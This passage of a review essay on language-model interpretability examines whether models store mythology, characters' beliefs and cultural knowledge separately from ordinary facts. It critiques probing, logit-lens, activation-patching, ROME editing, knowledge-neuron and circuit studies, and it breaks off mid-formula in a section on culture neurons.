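| Model | Passage contradicts stored knowledge | Passage agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.1 | −7.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +16.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | −7.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.9 | +1.7 |

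Contradicting passages turned the vector further than agreeing ones did in every model, most clearly in the two largest. A myth about the cause of thunder also contradicts stored physics, so, by extrapolation, a mythological frame might have its largest effect in the later layers. However, the contradicting passages are written as fact, whereas "In Norse mythology" does not dispute the physics. The models may also have lacked some of the knowledge that the passages were meant to contradict, because the dataset was built around larger models.

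### A frame can be readable where the network does not use it

Experiments with characters' beliefs come closer to testing conditional truth, because the prompt contains one answer that is true according to the character and another that is true in reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

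A linear probe on the colour words classified each colour as belonging to Anna's belief or to reality with perfect accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The words "believes" and "in reality" come just before the colours, and the probe could have succeeded by picking up traces of them. Its accuracy therefore does not establish the usual conclusion of a layer study, that the network separates belief from reality in its first layer.

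To find out what the network uses, Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions with a particular property: copying that part of the activation from one prompt into another changes the answer. They found two such sets, which do different jobs:

- **The value.** One set carries the colour. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect in three models. They carry no label for belief or reality.
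- **The frame.** Another set acts at the end of the question. Copying it from a question about belief made the model give Anna's colour instead of the real one, and it did so in every test case without importing a colour from the other prompt. A separate set did the same for reality.

Deleting the belief directions at the end of the question cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. So the frame is readable at the colour word from the start, but the network selects between the frames later in the text, after processing the question.

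The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extended this to paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. In three small models, directions trained to choose the answer in one kind of frame also worked in the others, with 71% to 89% of their full effect above a random baseline. Paintings were a partial exception. A few attention heads, different ones for the painted and the real colour, then pushed the colours towards the output, in layers 31 to 33 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and layers 16 to 20 of 32 in Pythia-2.8b.

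These results favour one shared signal for content and a separate signal for the frame. But the text gave both colours a sentence or two earlier, so the model only had to retrieve them from the context. To answer a question about Thor, a model has to retrieve the myth from its weights, and these results don't show that it selects between learned traditions in the same way.

### Attention heads and the parts that write the signal

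Researchers can also read a layer's contribution before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Each layer's attention has several heads with their own weights, and each head adds a separate vector to the stream.

Several studies have found clearer signals in the outputs of individual attention heads than in the residual stream as a whole. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested both against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard describe the results for single heads as particularly encouraging. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, probes on head outputs consistently outperformed probes on whole-layer activations.

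Attention heads can also carry information about a character's view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by how well they predicted what a story's main character believed and, separately, what was actually true. Some heads were reliably more than 75% accurate across 100 random splits of the data.

According to Steele and colleagues, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that beliefs matching reality became readable in the earliest layers and a character's beliefs only at intermediate depth. Separate places for universal facts and conditional truths would produce this pattern, but so could the extra step of inferring what the character saw. Extra steps also delay readability for city counts.

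Vicidomini compared attention with the feed-forward blocks in 14 small models. At the layer where truth was most readable, it could be read more accurately from the attention output alone than from the feed-forward output in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.845 for attention, 0.734 for the feed-forward block and 0.792 for the full stream. This does not show that attention stores the facts, because the probe was applied at a full stop, and information about the claim can reach that position only through attention.

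The choice of token affects the probe scores. When Vicidomini left off the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and probes scored slightly above chance even before the first layer, at 0.534 on average, because they were picking up differences between the answer words. With the full stop in place, they scored exactly 0.5 at that point.

### Weak knowledge and mixed material

A truth signal could also look different for myths simply because the model knows them less well. Vicidomini proposes that truth lies mostly along one direction when a model knows the facts, and spreads over more directions when it does not. The test compares a single direction with a full linear probe, which can combine many. A wide gap between their scores means that one direction misses much of the signal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

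| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, of which it knows about a third | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Weak knowledge lowered both scores considerably but barely widened the gap. Mixing two kinds of material widened it much more. The paper's figures do not support its claim that the gap shrinks as knowledge grows within each model family. The instruction-tuned Gemma had slightly less knowledge than the base version but a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098), and the Granite model with more knowledge had a slightly larger gap than the other.

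A single direction fitted to physics, scripture and sagas together may separate true from false statements poorly, even if each subject has a clear truth signal. A probe can also find no signal because the model doesn't know the facts. In OLMo-2-1B, directions fitted to one type of fact at a time reached an AUROC of 0.6 for only 13 of 33 types, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. If a probe finds no truth signal for a little-known religion, the model may not know its doctrines.

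### Why a peak is not an address

A probe can do best at a different layer from the one where the network stores the knowledge, because information persists in the residual stream. If layer 6 writes a truth signal, a probe can still find it at layer 15. The probe's score at each layer depends on how much of the signal has been written by then, how clearly it stands out from everything else in the vector, and how much the layers in between have obscured it.

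Vicidomini demonstrated the last of these by switching off the feed-forward blocks in the three layers after the peak. This raised the AUROC at the end of those layers in all nine models tested, including from 0.712 to 0.815 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The peak was therefore partly where other processing began to cover the signal. The peak's position also varied between models for statements from the same collection, from layer 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B to layer 20 of 32 in a Granite model.

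Difficulty alone can move a peak even within one model. Suppose that a network handles two sets of claims with the same weights, in the same layers and along the same truth direction. The signal grows until layer 16 and then fades. The only difference is that it is four times as strong for the easy claims, perhaps because their names are more common in the training text. Here s measures the strength of the signal, and AUROC = Φ(s/√2) as before:

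| Layer | s, easy claims | AUROC, easy claims | s, hard claims | AUROC, hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

The easy claims reach their best score at layer 8 and the hard ones at layer 16, although the network treats them identically. AUROC for the easy claims reaches its maximum at layer 8, so it can't rise any further even though the signal is still growing. If the easy claims were about capitals and the hard ones about a little-known pantheon, a researcher might conclude that the network stores religion in later layers than geography. If the easy claims were instead about famous myths and the hard ones about obscure chemistry, the same network would seem to store science in later layers than myth.

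Dividing each s by its own maximum removes the illusion here, since both columns become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. This division would not help if one set of claims needed an extra step, such as getting from "the Norse moon deity" to Máni before retrieving his sex. The researcher would then have to match the number of steps as well as the familiarity of the names. The same caution applies to reports on which layers carry cultural identity or change when a model trains on falsehoods.

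Even perfectly matched curves would not show whether the two kinds of claim are stored in the same place. Two sets of weights in the same layer can each store one kind and write their results into the residual stream at the same depth, and no probe on the stream could distinguish this from a single shared store.

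## Where mythological knowledge appears: tracing gods and folk motifs through 18 models

The moon-deity example relied on the assumption that a network keeps track of which tradition a claim belongs to. The most direct evidence that it does comes from Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They traced gods, spirits and magical objects through 18 open models with about 1 to 34 billion parameters, and concluded that the models distinguish mythological traditions internally far better than their answers suggest. The evidence for the internal distinction is fairly good, but the evidence for the gap is weaker because it compares recognising a name with recalling one.

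### One sky god in ten traditions

The material comes from Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of elements that recur in folk tales around the world. The researchers chose 27 motifs, such as the sun god, the household spirit and the theft of fire. For each motif, they named a figure or object from each of ten traditions (Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian), citing an old text or a modern scholarly work. Four of the 270 entries have no real counterpart in their tradition and do not count towards the answer scores.

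For the supreme sky god, the answer key has Zeus for Greek, Jupiter for Roman, Thor for Norse and Ukko for Finnish mythology. The researchers used four instruments on entries like these:

- A linear probe on the activations over "Ukko", in the sentence "Ukko embodies the role of the supreme sky god", picks one of the ten traditions.
- In the free-answer test, the model has to name the supreme sky god of Finnish mythology. It gets the question in five wordings and must answer "Ukko" to at least three.
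- The logit lens, applied at the end of that question, shows the layer at which the first piece of "Ukko" becomes the highest-scoring word.
- Activation patching copies activations from the Greek question into the Finnish one and checks whether "Zeus" then scores above "Ukko".

The answer key has problems that affect the free answers most. The main text calls this motif "the supreme sky god", but the full listing calls it "Thunder-god's weapon". The natural Norse answer to the second description is the hammer Mjölnir, so the key's "Thor" is wrong if the models received that one. "Odin" is a good answer to the first, since the researchers describe him as the chief Norse sky god. The Indian entry is Vajra, a weapon and not a god. Other motifs are vague. For a taboo on looking at someone, the Greek answer is Orpheus, though a model could reasonably reply "Medusa".

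### Reading the tradition from the name

The probe's best layer reached an accuracy of 61% to 88%, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing. Spelling also gives clues to a name's origin, so the researchers trained a second classifier only on short runs of letters from each name, and it reached 60%. The probes did significantly better than this classifier in 17 of the 18 models, all except the small Gemma-4-E2B.

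The name comes first in the sentence, and attention passes information only forwards, so the activations over "Ukko" contain nothing about the role that follows. The probe therefore tests whether the activations identify the name itself as Finnish. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy was 53% before the first layer, slightly below the spelling classifier's, and rose to 88% at layer 8 of 32. The early layers seem to add something the model has learned about the name.

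The information the models add may not be mythological. Several Finnish entries are ordinary words or transparent compounds, such as Päivä ("day") and Maailmanpuu ("world tree"). A model has learned much more Finnish vocabulary than a classifier trained on 270 names, and a probe could succeed by detecting the word's language. Testing the same probe on Finnish surnames and kitchen utensils would help show whether it detects mythology or only Finnish.

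Even if the probe does detect the tradition, that is information about culture, not about whether a claim is true. The researchers did not test false pairings such as "Ukko is the Greek sky god", so their probe differs from the fiction probes, which separated claims that hold in a story from claims that don't. All ten categories were mythologies, so the results also cannot show whether the network marks Ukko as mythical rather than real. In terms of the moon-deity example, the study offers evidence for the frame signal f, but not for the match between claim and frame.

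### Recognising a name and recalling it

The models gave the right name for only 9% to 43% of entries when they answered freely in English. To make the task more like the probe's, the researchers also offered the names from all ten traditions as options. For the Finnish sky god, the model had to choose Ukko over Zeus, Thor and the rest. These are the results for four of the models and the average for all 18:

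| Model | Probe names the tradition | Model picks the name from ten | Model produces the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Llama-3.2-1B's multiple-choice score is low partly because it seldom replied with a letter.

In every model, the most common outcome for an entry was that the probe identified the tradition correctly but the model gave the wrong name. Chelombitko and colleagues call this "decoding suppression", meaning that the network represents the distinction but loses it in the final step from activations to words. The gap between probe and answer was smaller in larger models, but it remained in every model family.

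The probe sentence and the multiple-choice options contain the name "Ukko", though, while the free question does not. A person can recognize that Ukko sounds Finnish and still fail to name the Finnish sky god, without having suppressed the name. To show suppression, a researcher would have to find "Ukko" in the activations while the model was processing the free question and giving a wrong answer, but the probe was never applied to that question. The drop of 41 percentage points from choosing an answer to producing one could come from failed recall. Some of it could also come from the vague descriptions, which matter less when the options show what kind of answer is wanted.

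The probe's score can also underestimate the model's knowledge. Gemma-4-31B chose the right name in 95% of multiple-choice questions, although the probe identified the tradition for only 69% of names. Four other models also scored higher on multiple choice than their probes did.

The errors only partly fit the idea that models replace answers from less famous traditions with answers from famous ones. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so it was not usually repeating one famous name such as Zeus. The multiple-choice test supports the idea better. On Roman questions, 49% of the errors were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if errors were spread evenly. But the answer key lists the same name for both traditions in five of the 27 motifs, including Apollo as sun god, so some of these errors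 may have been the right name in the wrong answer position.

### The name surfaces late, as other answers do

With the logit lens, the correct name first became the top word for at least 5% of entries at a depth of 0.88 to 0.97 (median 0.96), where 1 is the last layer. Most models never reached 25% at any layer, so these depths describe when the easiest names appear. Greek and Roman names came first. With a looser criterion, the other eight traditions followed about 1.3 layers later in a 32-layer network.

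Neither the study nor its appendices include a control set of ordinary facts, so we can't tell whether mythological names appear unusually late. Other papers suggest that late answers are common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the first token of a three-token factual answer emerged, on average, at about layer 27 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. *MicroLens* (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing a given US city, and the answer appeared at a median of layer 27 of 34. Both results are somewhat earlier than a relative depth of 0.96, but the models, lenses and thresholds all differ.

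The choice of lens can greatly change the layer at which a fact seems to appear. In *MicroLens*, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" only from layer 22 with the logit lens, but from about layer 7 with another method, the J-lens. Replacing Texas with California at that word made the model answer "Sacramento", so the state was affecting the answer and was not just a by-product of the lens. Similarly, a network might resolve "the Finnish sky god" to Ukko in its early layers, in a form that the logit lens cannot read until much later. Chelombitko and colleagues accept that the lens may detect names late and rely on it only for the order of events, in which the culture becomes readable before the name.

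That order is less informative than it seems because the two measurements use different prompts. The probe identifies the culture from a sentence that begins with "Ukko", while the lens tests for "Ukko" as the model processes a question that already contains the word "Finnish". The probe's peak also varies widely across models, from layer 3 of 30 in one Gemma model to layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

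### What the swap between traditions shows

In the patching test, swaps in the first third of the network had little effect. The effect then grew and peaked at a median depth of 0.89, where the imported name outscored the original in 75% of cases in the median model. By this point, the activations at the end of the question carry information that determines which tradition's name the model scores higher.

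However, the design makes a late peak likely, because the researchers swapped the vector at the last token of the question. Swapping it after the last layer would replace one question's output with the other's. An early swap should do little, because later layers can still draw information from the word "Finnish" at its own position. Swapping the activations over "Finnish" itself might have changed the answer much earlier. The swap also replaces the whole vector, so it may carry over the already computed name "Zeus" rather than a separate "Greek" signal. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on characters' beliefs by copying only a few directions.

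The samples were also small. By default, the test used five motifs and four pairs of traditions, at every fourth layer. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the researchers estimated the effect from the logit lens instead. The results support late use of the frame at the end of the question, but they don't rule out earlier use elsewhere in the text.

### The language of the question

The researchers also asked each question in a living language associated with the tradition, such as Finnish for Finnish myths and Italian for Roman ones. English did slightly better overall, at 23% against 19%, but the difference depended on the tradition:

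| Tradition | Accuracy in English minus accuracy in the other language |
|---|---|
| Greek | +24 points |
| Egyptian (asked in Arabic) | +18 points |
| Mesopotamian (both versions in English) | −4 points |
| Finnish | −6 points |
| Chinese | −7 points |

Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that each mythology is easiest to retrieve in the language most often used to write about it. The large English advantages for Greek and Egyptian myths fit this explanation. The Finnish and Chinese results are much weaker evidence, because just rewording the Mesopotamian questions in English made a four-point difference.

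Better evidence that language matters is that models succeeded on different entries in different languages. Success on one wording of a question correlated at 0.57 with success on another wording in the same language, but at only 0.29 with success on a wording in the other language. Counting an entry as correct if the model passed in either language raised the average from 26% for the better single language to 34%. A control with ten English wordings produced a smaller gain, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole increase. A model may therefore store a myth in its weights but be able to retrieve it in only one of the languages, in which case an English-only test would underestimate the model's knowledge.

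### Why another study found cultures entangled

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, found a different result using everyday knowledge from 14 countries and regions. Their method, CultureScope, has a model answer a question, such as where people from Greece like to go on holiday. It then combines the activations over the nouns and verbs in the answer and pastes them into a second prompt, which makes the model list related items. For Greece, the list included Santorini and Rhodes, but also Istanbul.

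To measure how far one culture's knowledge turns up in another's lists, they first calculate how distinctive each item k is for a culture y:

χ(k, y) = max(0, g − E)² / E

Here g is how often the item appears in that culture's lists, and E is how often it would appear if items were spread across cultures in proportion to the length of their lists. The flattening score from culture A to culture B is the sum of χ(k, A) over every item that is also distinctive for B. Suppose a festival food appears nine times for China and four times for South Korea, and E is 1 for both. The food adds (9 − 1)² = 64 to the score from China to South Korea, but only (4 − 1)² = 9 to the score in the other direction.

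The strong links often ran between neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Cultures for which the models generated few items, such as Assam and Ethiopia, had weak links. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned little about these cultures, and so having little to confuse with other cultures.

Chelombitko and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the disagreement. CultureScope uses open-ended questions about daily life, whereas the mythology study uses a closed set of names with one accepted answer each. CultureScope also scores overlap within the representation, while the mythology study checks whether the model's final output is the right name. They add that both problems could exist in the same model.

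The two findings are also compatible because a probe needs only one reliable difference between Greek and Roman names, which it can find even if most of what the network represents about the two pantheons is the same. Some overlap between cultures is also correct, since neighbouring countries do share foods and games. Because CultureScope pools items from all layers, it cannot show whether cultures become more or less entangled in deeper layers.

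### Internal paths follow the language more than the culture

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the internal paths Gemma 2 2B takes when it answers questions about seven countries. They used 50 questions about everyday culture, rewritten as sentences for the model to complete, and represented each path as a network of features linked by their influence on one another. The overlap between two paths ranges from 0, when they share no links, to 1, when they are identical.

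The overlap was only 0.02 to 0.03 when the language changed from English to Spanish and the country stayed the same, compared with 0.15 to 0.56 when the country changed and the language stayed English. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model keeps cultural understanding mainly in paths that depend on language.

Different words activate different features from the first layer onwards, so the overlap between languages would be low even if both paths drew on the same stored fact. The overlaps within a language are also hard to explain by culture. In South Korean wording, questions about the United States and China had an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for questions about South and North Korea. The researchers do not explain the Korean result, which may partly reflect incidental differences in wording. Adding a mythological prefix also changes the words, so a low overlap between "Thor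 makes thunder" and "In Norse mythology, Thor makes thunder" would not show that the network stores myth in a separate place.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* provides contrary evidence on the role of language. Models gave more culturally appropriate answers when the prompt named the culture, and the mechanism behind this was the same across languages and tasks. A shared mechanism for selecting a culture could exist alongside language-specific routes to the facts. Steele and colleagues found a similar division for characters' beliefs. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that some individual neurons contribute to understanding all cultures, while others contribute to understanding only one.

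## Searching the weights: editing, neurons and circuits for different kinds of knowledge

Probes cannot show whether a network stores science and mythology in separate weights, so researchers have to damage or rewrite part of the network and see which knowledge changes. They have mostly done this with encyclopedic facts, and sometimes with grammar, common sense, dated facts and everyday culture. They seem to have barely studied religious doctrine and myth.

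### Tracing one fact and rewriting it

The methods that most later work uses or criticises come from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally, so that it predicts "Seattle", and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
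3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks seemed to matter most there. Their effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the network reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

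To test this, they rewrote the weights of a single block, for example to move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the block's second weight matrix W as a memory that converts a key vector k into a value vector Wk. The key k\* represents "The Space Needle". An optimiser finds a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

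Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the output for any other key k changes by k\* · k times as much. A key perpendicular to k\* keeps its old value, and one with a cosine of 0.2 gets a fifth of the change.

In GPT-2 XL, these edits made the new answer more probable than the true one in almost every edited prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after the edit, down from 78.1% before.

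ROME can therefore change one fact and leave most others intact, even if a single matrix stores them all. This weakens an obvious test for separate storage, which is to edit a myth and check that the model still answers physics questions correctly. The model would probably pass this test under shared storage too, as long as the keys for "Thor" and "heated air" differ.

The method also does not account for frames. Its key is an average over 50 random snippets of text, each followed by the subject's name, so that the edit works whatever comes before the name. This suits facts about the Space Needle, which don't depend on the frame, but an edit that gave Thor a sword might apply after both "In Norse mythology" and "In Marvel comics". Meng and colleagues tested only factual associations, and note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

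### Why a successful edit does not give an address

Edits generalised best when made in the same middle layers that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. The two methods agree on average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right.

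Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Yet ROME edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other tested layer except the last achieved over 96%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer explained only 0.1 percentage points more.

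Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks, in case writing in a new fact was the wrong test. They erased the old fact, strengthened it, or forced the model to produce it from a noisy subject, as in tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at layer 6 could therefore change the model's answer about Thor's hammer even if layer 6 doesn't store Norse mythology.

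*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, reports a similar problem with attention heads. It starts from an established method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA. The method uses a probe to pick the 16 heads, out of 1,024, from which truth is easiest to read, then adds a difference-of-means vector to their outputs. Doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well, so the chosen heads looked special.

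The comparison changed when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, rewarding truthful answers over false ones. Edits at random heads were often as good as edits at the chosen ones, and about as good as training the output weights of every head. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, although truth was not especially readable from any of the five.

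The probe-chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers, so they may still be related to what the model represents as true. But a finding that some heads control answers about religion would be weak evidence unless the study also tested the same optimised edit on randomly chosen heads.

### Grammar and facts in the same layers

A "knowledge neuron" is a single unit in a feed-forward block that supposedly helps to store a fact. Researchers find one by raising a unit's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the answer responds. Damai Dai and colleagues had earlier used this method to trace each fact to between two and five neurons.

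In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for knowledge neurons involved in grammar. English speakers say "those horses" and not "that horses" purely by convention, so grammar contrasts usefully with facts about the world. In BERT, a small model from 2018, they found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. They identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that".

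The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and were about as concentrated. So this method does not place grammar, a linguistic convention, at a different depth from facts. However, many of the facts used for comparison, such as a person's native language, are themselves conventions or depend on them. The method also places facts in the top layers, whereas tracing places them in the middle, so the measured depth depends partly on the technique.

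Switching off the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical predictions. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can describe a singular noun. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together.

They found similar limits in the editing method ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that feed-forward blocks store patterns for producing words, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. An edit to a myth could likewise change "Thor carries a hammer" without affecting "Mjölnir belongs to Thor".

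### Circuits for four kinds of knowledge

A fact may depend on several parts working together. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated GPT-2 Medium, another small, old model, as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They removed connections one at a time and restored only those whose removal noticeably lowered the probability of the right answer. They then ran the remaining circuit on its own.

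The last column below gives the share of questions for which the circuit alone ranked the right answer among its top ten words. These are the same questions used to build the circuits. The full model scored 1.00 on every task but one.

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | Connections per circuit | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Antonyms, first letters of words | 230–573 | 0.72–1.00 |
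| Commonsense | The colour inside a fruit | 102–433 | 0.20–0.70 |
| Factual | Capital cities, national languages | 92–451 | 0.60–1.00 |
| Bias | Religion guessed from a name | 226–423 | 0.50–1.00 |

The circuits kept over 70% of the model's performance on average with less than 10% of the graph. Their sizes overlap so much that the kind of knowledge doesn't predict size well. For example, the capital-city circuit has 451 connections and the circuit for names and religions has 423. But two circuits of equal size may share most of their parts or none, so these counts cannot show whether the network stores the four kinds of knowledge separately. The religion task also concerns stereotypes about who believes what, rather than whether a doctrine is true.

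Yao and colleagues traced "The official language of France is French" through its circuit. One attention head attends to the words for the relation and outputs terms such as "language". Another brings information from "France" to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward block in layer 17 combines them, and "French" becomes the top-ranked word. The network can retrieve different facts about France depending on which relation the prompt names. By analogy, the word "Norse" might help select Máni as the answer to a question about the moon deity, even if the network has no separate region for Norse mythology.

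### Is common sense more scattered?

Commonsense knowledge could plausibly be stored differently because it often has many acceptable answers. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) adapted causal tracing to prompts such as one about someone who is about to marry and wants to "live happily ever after". Because the answers are whole phrases, it used two other models to score how close the output was to the expected answer after each restoration.

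For 2,300 prompts covering 23 types of relation, the important feed-forward blocks were mainly in the early and middle layers, but most attention layers also contributed. The researchers place single facts in early and middle feed-forward blocks and conclude that common sense is more dispersed.

The difference could come from the length of the answers, which average 16 tokens. Producing a phrase uses more of the network than producing "Apple", whatever kind of knowledge the phrase expresses. A second experiment compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer. It gives little extra support because the paper first treats a similarity near zero as a sign that a layer contributes a lot, and later as a sign that it contributes little.

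Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion using shorter texts. They asked GPT-2 Large and XL whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible. The original models did poorly, and tracing showed no pattern. Once the models were fine-tuned on the task, tracing showed clear effects in particular layers at the subject, the verb and the object. A version of MEMIT that edited these places corrected the models' mistakes better than further fine-tuning did, scoring about 11 points higher on F1.

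So common sense looked scattered in one experiment, absent in another, and localised after fine-tuning on the task. The fine-tuning may have created a compact mechanism for answering "true" or "false", rather than revealing where the model already stored the knowledge.

Differences in how well a model has learned a fact can produce similar contrasts. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) sorts such predictions into exact recall, shortcuts based on names or wording, and guesses. In causal tracing of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, the familiar peak at the end of the subject's name was clear only for exact recall.

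When they mixed the three types in roughly equal numbers, the peak reappeared, even though two-thirds of the sample came from types that didn't show it on their own. They also judged that a model would be likely to use shortcuts on 510 of the 1,209 facts in the original tracing work. Familiarity can therefore distort tracing as well as probing. A model may recall Thor's hammer but guess the role of an obscure Norse spirit from its name, and tracing could then show different patterns for two facts from the same mythology.

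### Attention heads that respond to dates

Some facts hold only at certain times, such as who is president of South Korea. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, built circuits for time-dependent facts about politicians, athletes and companies, and for timeless ones such as the colour inside a fruit and the values of Roman numerals. Most feed-forward blocks in the circuits served both kinds of fact. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for time-dependent facts and in none for timeless facts, but no head was exclusive to timeless facts.

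They then switched off these "temporal heads": two in Llama 2, and one in each of the other models. The figures for facts are the average probability of the correct answer:

| Chat model | Dated facts | Timeless facts | General questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

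The damage is selective but modest, since most of the model's performance on dated facts survived. The errors are more informative, because without the heads Llama 2 often favoured someone who had been president in a different year. It could still retrieve presidents but was worse at matching them to dates.

The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they do more than detect digits. They may still be general date readers, which would be inactive in a question about fruit because it contains no date. Researchers could test this by putting a year in front of the timeless facts and seeing whether the heads become part of those circuits too.

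A date is also a simpler kind of context than a belief system. Who was president in 1999 doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, whereas nineteenth-century physicists accepted that an aether carries light, which was false even then. Temporal heads might help a model find the right president for a given year without helping it separate what people believed from what was true.

### Neurons that respond to a culture

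Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to English-speaking, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian culture. Their 85.2 million tokens of text include proverbs, fairy tales, survey answers about values, and examples of politeness. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text from each culture and rescaled the six rates to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

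H = −Σ q ln q

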